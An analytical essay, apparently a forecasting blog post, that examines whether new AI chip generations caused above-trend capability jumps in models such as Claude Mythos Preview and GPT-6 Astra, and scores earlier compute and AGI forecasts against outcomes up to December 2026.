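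The hardware used to train Mythos Preview is also unknown. Anthropic's system card describes the model's data sources, filtering and post-training, but not the chips. Some analysts infer that Anthropic used Hopper chips or Amazon's Trainium, but no primary source confirms either. If they are right, the clearest above-trend gain of the period did not depend on Blackwell. If Anthropic used Blackwell, Mythos Preview would be the best available example of a jump that followed a new chip generation. Until Anthropic discloses more, the model can't be counted as evidence for or against the view that new chips predict jumps in capability.

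### Mythos Preview against other developers

Anthropic's trend line includes only Claude models. To compare Mythos Preview with the whole industry, pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* estimates its score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmarks that Epoch AI and Anthropic had in common gave an estimate of 160.35, about one month ahead of the industry's trend. Replacing one flawed benchmark and adding several others raised the lead to two months.

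The two comparisons differ because earlier Claude models had scored below OpenAI's on this kind of index. thezvi reports a similar analysis by Ramez Naam, in which Claude went from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether that analysis was meaningful. thezvi thinks the comparison is informative but that the right trend is still the one set by earlier Claude models. Whatever made those models score poorly on the index should also have lowered Mythos's score, so catching up was a real change.

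Comparing one developer's models with each other is the right way to judge whether its new approach worked. Judging whether the best available AI advanced unusually quickly requires comparing the leading models of all developers, and on that measure Mythos Preview was barely above trend. If a chip generation moved the whole frontier, the jump would have to appear in this industry-wide comparison.

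The estimates also vary widely between tests. Every comparison in the table except the first is with the best earlier models from any developer.

| Measure | Estimated months ahead of trend | Range or known problem |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Claude models only | 5–7 | Large error bars |
| Estimated public index | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Estimated public index, revised benchmarks | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 10 | Many invalid problems |
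| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 3 | Possible memorisation |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 1.2 | Disputed answers |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| pointestimate's pooled cyber tests | 0.75 | Up to 2.6 at the 90th percentile |

SWE-bench Verified shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. Scores on it had barely moved for nearly a year, so any large rise was bound to look far ahead of trend. OpenAI had also found that at least 82 of its 500 problems were faulty, mostly because their tests rejected correct solutions. Without memorisation, cheating or luck, a model should have scored at most about 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Anthropic maintains that memorisation doesn't mainly explain the model's gains on these benchmarks, but pointestimate doubts this for SWE-bench Verified.

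The dates are also not quite comparable, because pointestimate dated other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. Dating it from a later public release would shrink or remove its lead.

### Why estimates of its cyber skills disagree

The two cyber estimates in the table differ by more than six months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit). On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A few weeks earlier, pointestimate had pooled a smaller set of tests and found both models roughly on trend.

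Part of the explanation is that Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. pointestimate wrote that no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The pooled estimate therefore evidently relied at least partly on the weaker version.

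The choice of tests also mattered. pointestimate considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks scores on CyberGym were already close to the effective maximum, which would hide a difference between two strong models. Much of the lead that Epoch AI measured came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, newer tests with more room for higher scores.

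Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for exploit development because it is based on harder tests and the version that partners received, but it covers only one field. A lead of seven months at writing exploits and one or two months overall is consistent with an unusually large gain in some skills.

The evidence is weaker for finding flaws in the first place. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder than before, and the rise may reflect that extra use rather than a more capable model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

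### GPT-6 Astra

Astra, released on 3 September 2026, combined a much larger run with Blackwell chips. OpenAI told reporters that the run was its "largest-ever", with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap".

The scores support that description on only some tests. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, which was only a few months old.

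| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's figures | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | – | 62.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
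| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result got the most attention. The test puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

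The size of that gain depends on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its actions. OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, which changed two settings to match real use more closely, and got 99.9%. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, as The Next Web reported. OpenAI does not state which harness produced Sol's 7.8%, so the 92-point rise may not compare like with like. Even 62.7% is eight times Sol's score, so Astra probably did improve a great deal on this test, but more than a third of its headline score depends on the harness.

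The software flaws in ExploitBench were public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored only 39% on it, but that was seven times Sol's score, which is better evidence of a real gain than the perfect score on the older version.

OpenAI's largest run did not give the company the lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning made up of expert questions in many subjects. In the same table, Astra scored 57.2%, while Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, scored 65.0%. OpenAI published no score for Sol.

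### One model, several index scores

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines a range of evaluations, so it should show more clearly whether Astra made a general leap, but its results changed within a week of the launch. In OpenAI's launch table, which used version 4.1.1 of the index, Astra led Sol by 0.3 points. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces Artificial Analysis's launch summary, which also described the two models' performance as similar. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points, six more than Sol. It did not name the version, but the index had evidently changed, because Astra's score had fallen by eight points while its lead had grown.

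The change also affected Astra's rank. Astra was 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1, but the two models were tied in the later scores. Artificial Analysis' page on the model gives a third score of 57, also without a version number. Comparing Astra's score from one date with Sol's from another could therefore show gains of very different sizes, or a large loss.

The six-point lead was also uneven across tests. Artificial Analysis found that Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical tasks at a computer's command line. Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, possibly because it took about half as many turns per task. Much of the improvement was in computer use and long technical work, where OpenAI had also added targeted training.

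OpenAI's launch material gives neither an Epoch Capabilities Index score nor a time horizon for Astra, but Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which allows a rough comparison with the trend. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. At one doubling every 131 days, the trend would have reached about 18 hours by September 2026. A horizon of 40 hours would be slightly more than one doubling above that, putting Astra about five months ahead of the trend.

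That lead is uncertain because GPT-5's figure comes from an older set of tasks and most of the human completion times in the newer set are estimates. Other models may also have moved ahead of the trend before Astra. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at 14 points a year in November, two months after Astra's release. One model has little effect on a fitted line, but a very large jump in general capability would have been easy to notice.

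### What the larger run may have bought

Some of the benefit of Astra's training may have gone into efficiency instead of higher scores. Artificial Analysis found that at its highest setting Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task on the index, about a third as many as Claude Fable 5.1 needed for the same score. As a coding agent, it used a third as many tokens as Sol. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored higher than Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

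tmychow had predicted something like this in 2025. Long reasoning is expensive, so a larger model that needs less of it can eventually be the cheaper way to reach a given result. Astra fits the prediction in part. Each of its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, and a task on the index cost about 60% more, but it matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. A capability index would miss this kind of gain altogether. The explanation is uncertain, however, because developers can also train a model to reason more briefly without making it larger.

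Astra's most dramatic scores don't by themselves show that it beat the trend, because a model can more than double its score on a hard test while its general capability grows at the normal rate. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 21.4% for Fable 5. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Anthropic's score rose from 17.4% to 31.4%, while OpenAI's models went from 18.1% to 41.4%. Yet the 5.1 generation was on Anthropic's existing AECI trend, and Anthropic is not known to have changed chips between the two models.

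Google also improved its models with no known change of chips. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis' index. That was a larger gain than Astra's six points, though the two may have been measured on different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis described Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, as only a small improvement on Carbon, at about 17% lower cost per task.

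OpenAI also changed too many things at once with Astra to isolate the effect of the hardware. It credits "big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and told reporters that other models had played a significant part in supervising the training. OpenAI had already used Blackwell for GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier, so if Astra's training did produce a jump, the number of chips is a more likely cause than their design.

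### How large an effect could these releases reveal?

Even if new chips do raise capability, the effect could be too small to detect in a single release. Suppose a developer replaced its H100s one for one with GB200s and used all the extra speed for one training run, making it 2.5 times larger than the trend would predict. If ten times more compute adds 8 to 12 index points, the larger run would add 3 to 5. That gain is about as large as the uncertainty in one model's score. The 95% interval for Claude Mythos 5's AECI score, for example, extends about 4 points either way.

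Averaging over four independent cases of similar accuracy would reduce the error to about 2 points. But the four models in this comparison are different kinds of cases. One had a larger run on older chips, one had new chips without a known larger run, one had both, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how to classify Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic also improved their methods between releases, and better methods alone can produce gains of this size.

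Developers also choose which models and scores outsiders see. OpenAI probably meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5 and gave it a lesser name when it fell short of expectations. A company can also delay a weak model, improve it or never release it, so models released under major new names are more likely to be the successes. Companies also pick the benchmarks in their launch tables and can leave out a predecessor's score.

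A very large effect would be easier to detect. A run with ten times the compute that the trend predicts should add 8 to 12 points, which would usually be detectable even with a measurement error of 4 points. None of these runs is known to have been close to that size. GPT-4.5 used about half the compute that the trend from GPT-4 would have predicted, and Astra's estimated total was also below that trend. Large runs that kept to the compute trend have produced models roughly in line with the capability trend. No developer has yet publicly tested a run far above the compute trend.

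## How have forecasts based on compute growth turned out?

Forecasts of how much computing hardware companies would build have been fairly accurate. Forecasts of the size of training runs were usually within a factor of about five. Most forecasts of capability can't be scored because their wording was too vague.

The best-known forecasts come from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether compute could technically grow fourfold a year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that year suggested that growth might soon slow for lack of power. In 2025, Epoch AI and Vladimir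 Nesov, who writes detailed forecasts of AI hardware, made narrower predictions.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Largest training cluster equals about 1 million H100s in 2026 | Right for sites, too high for known runs |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Compute 100 times GPT-4's "very likely to happen by the end of 2027" | Nearly reached |
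| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" | Cannot be judged |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP "will likely be feasible by the end of this decade" | Open |
| Forum post | 2024 | GPU growth "will slow down significantly directly after GPT-5" (33% confidence) | Wrong on run size, GPU count unknown |
| Nesov | Early 2025 | In 2026, "some Blackwell-trained models, using 2x-4x more compute" | Right on chips, roughly right on size |
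| Josh You | 2025 | No run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027 | Probably wrong |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | GPT-6 "will probably be trained on more compute than GPT-4.5" | Probably right |
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Colossus 2 more than doubles the capacity of the largest site by the end of 2026 | Right |

### Chips and data centres

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to equal about 100,000 H100s in 2024, 1 million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. Colossus 1 reached the first figure in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.5 million by November 2026. But the chips at one site don't necessarily all train the same model. GPT-6 Astra's training run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, which is a quarter of the 2026 forecast if "training cluster" means the chips used in one run.

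Aschenbrenner's power forecast for 2028 looks too high. He assumed 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, which is about right for the GB200 but around three times what Rubin should need. He therefore had power rising tenfold, from 1 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for electrical power at a single site doubles every ten months, which is about fivefold growth in two years. The record for computing power doubles every seven months, which is nearly elevenfold growth over the same period. So he could be right about computing power and still overstate electrical power by a factor of two.

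The last forecast in the table comes from *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), which calculates how many such runs the site could complete each month. Colossus 2 now has about three times that site's capacity. The forecast was easier than most because large sites take about two years to build and the plans were already known, which probably explains much of the success of hardware forecasts.

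Forecasts of AI investment and revenue have also been fairly accurate. Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, and the large technology companies are on course to spend $770 billion, though some of that is for other purposes. He also expected a large technology company's AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do* (2026), an evaluation written mostly by Anthropic's Claude, called this his clearest miss because the highest figure in March was $60 billion. That seems harsh, because revenue was growing at least as fast as he assumed. He assumed $10 billion in early 2025 and a doubling every six months, which gives only $45–50 billion by March 2026 and $100 billion in the autumn, a few months after the date he gave.

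### The size of training runs

Astra's training compute is estimated at 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 75 times GPT-4's. Over the 42 months between the two releases, Aschenbrenner's growth rate would have produced a 56-fold increase, Epoch AI's rate of fourfold a year a 128-fold increase, and the current estimate of fivefold a year a 280-fold increase. The two slower rates came closest, but the estimate for Astra could be several times too high or too low, so it is too uncertain to show which of the two is more accurate.

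Nesov was right that Blackwell-trained models would appear in 2026, since OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and Astra in September. The forecast multiple is harder to check because the baseline depends on the arithmetic used in training. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the largest models of early 2025 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if developers trained them in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. Astra used 5.3 times the 16-bit estimate and 2.7 times the 8-bit estimate, and only the 2.7 multiple is within the forecast range.

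Astra's estimated compute is between 1.4 and 13 times GPT-4.5's, depending on the hardware estimate and precision assumed for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 did not depend on the exact multiple. Epoch AI also warned that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

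The Effective Altruism Forum post was wrong from its first step, the assumption that GPT-5 would use about 250,000 GPUs, ten times as many as GPT-4. It also assumed that another tenfold increase would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 GW, which did not exist. OpenAI instead made GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and then made a much larger run for GPT-6, so run size did not stall after GPT-5. However, the post's literal claim was about the number of GPUs, and OpenAI has not published that number for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 may have used as many as 100,000 GPUs, and if so, the number has grown little since.

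Commenters persuaded the post's author that the claim was probably wrong, because developers can train one model across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) later supported them, calculating that 10 GW of capacity spread across sites could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The author had given the claim only a 33% chance and listed a smaller GPT-5 among the reasons for doubt. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 33% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.33 squared, or 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a coin-flip forecast.

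You's forecast, by contrast, was too cautious. He told Transformer that 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time and needed many of them for customers and experiments. But OpenAI kept adding chips, and each GB200 provided as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so a little over 100,000 GPUs were probably enough for Astra to exceed 10^27 FLOP, about four months before You's earliest date.

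Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is harder to prove wrong because it covers only what will be possible, not whether developers will pay for it. It assumes that chips will become 4 times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic will double efficiency again, and that training runs will last 3 times as long. A run 5,000 times larger than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would then use only about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW. Starting from Astra's estimated total, compute would have to grow about threefold a year to reach the forecast 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. That is slower than the current trend, so the forecast is on course.

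### What models would be able to do

Aschenbrenner stated his main capability forecast in two ways. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a claim that would not be proven wrong if AGI did not arrive by then. Elsewhere in the same essay he wrote "We are on course for AGI by 2027", but added that the error bars were large and that progress could stall.

Aschenbrenner defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, more strictly than most, as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. By that definition, his forecast remains open until the end of 2027. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and said that Astra likely marks its onset, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. If OpenAI is right, the forecast came true more than a year early. But Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI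 claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, found many of the usual weaknesses in Astra's benchmark results, and neither Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met an employee's standard on Epoch AI's own work.

He also predicted a gain as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. Nobody can measure whether a model has made another jump of that size. He based the prediction on a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute in the four years after GPT-4, which is almost as hard to check because estimates depend on how fast methods have improved. If they have improved threefold a year, Astra's effective compute is about 3,500 times GPT-4's and the forecast is far behind schedule. At tenfold a year, it is about 240,000 times GPT-4's and the forecast has already been met.

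Some of his more specific predictions have held up well. He wrote that the next models would likely outperform the best experts in some fields. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open math problems. In June 2024 he also suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and think for much longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later. He made that prediction by looking at what models did badly at the time, and he would not have reached it by counting compute.

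In his early-2025 forecast, Nesov also expected Blackwell to bring "a lot of apparent progress in capabilities and reduced prices" by late 2025, and thought the public would struggle to attribute this to the chips. Capability rose and prices fell, but both trends began before Blackwell and he didn't specify how much either would change, so the outcome is weak evidence about the chips' effect.

### Where the errors came from

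Changes in training methods caused the largest errors in forecasts about individual models. Forecasters in 2024 commonly assumed that GPT-5 would be much larger than GPT-4, but reasoning training made a smaller model the better choice. Delays mattered less, since a training run large enough to continue the old GPT pattern came about a year late, which is a modest error for forecasts that look several years ahead. The biggest problem with capability forecasts was vague wording, which made it impossible to tell whether they were wrong.

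Other reviewers have reached similar verdicts. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a partly AI-written scorecard published in June on Aschenbrenner's essays of the same name, rated three of his predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind.

The good record of compute forecasts is less impressive than it looks. Aschenbrenner took his growth rates from Epoch AI, and the verdicts in this section also rely on its estimates, so an error in Epoch AI's data could make a forecast look right. There are also only a few forecasts, and people are more likely to revisit famous ones.

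### Forecasts still open

| Due | Forecaster | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | About 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP |
| 2027 | Nesov | Largest models use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| End of 2027 | Aschenbrenner | Models can do the work of an AI researcher |
| 2028 | Nesov | Largest models use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2028 | Aschenbrenner | Largest cluster equals about 10 million H100s |
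| After 2027–2029 | Nesov | Compute grows three to four times more slowly |
| 2030 | Epoch AI | A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible |

Secrecy could make the first forecast look wrong even if developers have trained 30 models. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so its count could stay below 30.

Nesov's 2026 estimates of run sizes assume three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, on about 1 GW of chips for the 2027 models and 3 GW for the 2028 models. Both estimates are close to the existing trend. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Astra, it would reach 6 × 10^27 FLOP in July 2027 and 2 × 10^28 around April 2028. If tenfold compute alone adds 8 to 12 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first run would add 5 to 7 points over Astra and the second 9 to 13. That is roughly half of what the index would gain by those dates at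 14 points a year, and the rest would have to come from better methods.

Nesov expects the 2028 models to be ahead of the 2026 ones by about as much as Claude Mythos 5 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, setting aside differences in post-training. Anthropic released those two models only about nine months apart, using every method it had to improve them, while Nesov expects a similar gain from larger pretraining runs to take two years. The forecast accounts for sparser models, which would double the benefit of a 15-fold increase in compute to 30-fold, and for a shortage of data, which would cut that to perhaps 20-fold.

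The later slowdown would be much easier to notice, because if compute grew three to four times more slowly than now, a tenfold increase would take four to six years instead of 17 months. However, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a data centre of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner estimated.

In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov also expected that OpenAI would be unable to serve models as large as 2026 pretraining allows to all its users until about 2028–2029, unless it got large numbers of Google's TPUs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users would get Astra within days. This may count against his forecast, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell because the company has not disclosed Astra's size.

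### A forecast that can fail

A forecast about a jump in capability needs a named model, an index, a trend line, a margin and a date. Someone who expects Rubin to produce a jump could write:

There is a 60% chance that, by 30 June 2028, OpenAI will release a model and state that it did all the pretraining on Rubin chips. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the first such model will score at least 8 points above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend is a straight line fitted to the models that set a record on the index between 1 September 2024 and 30 November 2026, extended to the new model's release date. The score is the first that Epoch AI publishes within 60 days of release.

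A forecaster who commits to judging the first such model can't wait for a better one. The trend line needs a fixed end date because a line refitted later would include the new model and hide part of its gain. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks, so the line and the new score must come from the same version of the index.

The margin of 8 points is about seven months of progress and twice the typical error in one model's score. A run with ten times the on-trend compute should add at least that much. The 10% figure is low because no release in 2025 or 2026 is known to have come near that margin on the index. Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead of the industry, only 1 to 2 points above the trend line.

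If the line passes through GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, it reaches about 186 in March 2028. A model released that month would need to score 194 for the forecast to succeed. The forecast would fail if the model scored 190, even though that score would probably set a record and earn excited reviews.

If the model cleared the margin, the gain could have come from the chips themselves or from a larger run, so the forecaster should predict the run's compute separately. The fivefold trend from Astra gives about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP for March 2028. If the model cleared the margin with a run of that size, something other than extra compute would have to explain the jump.
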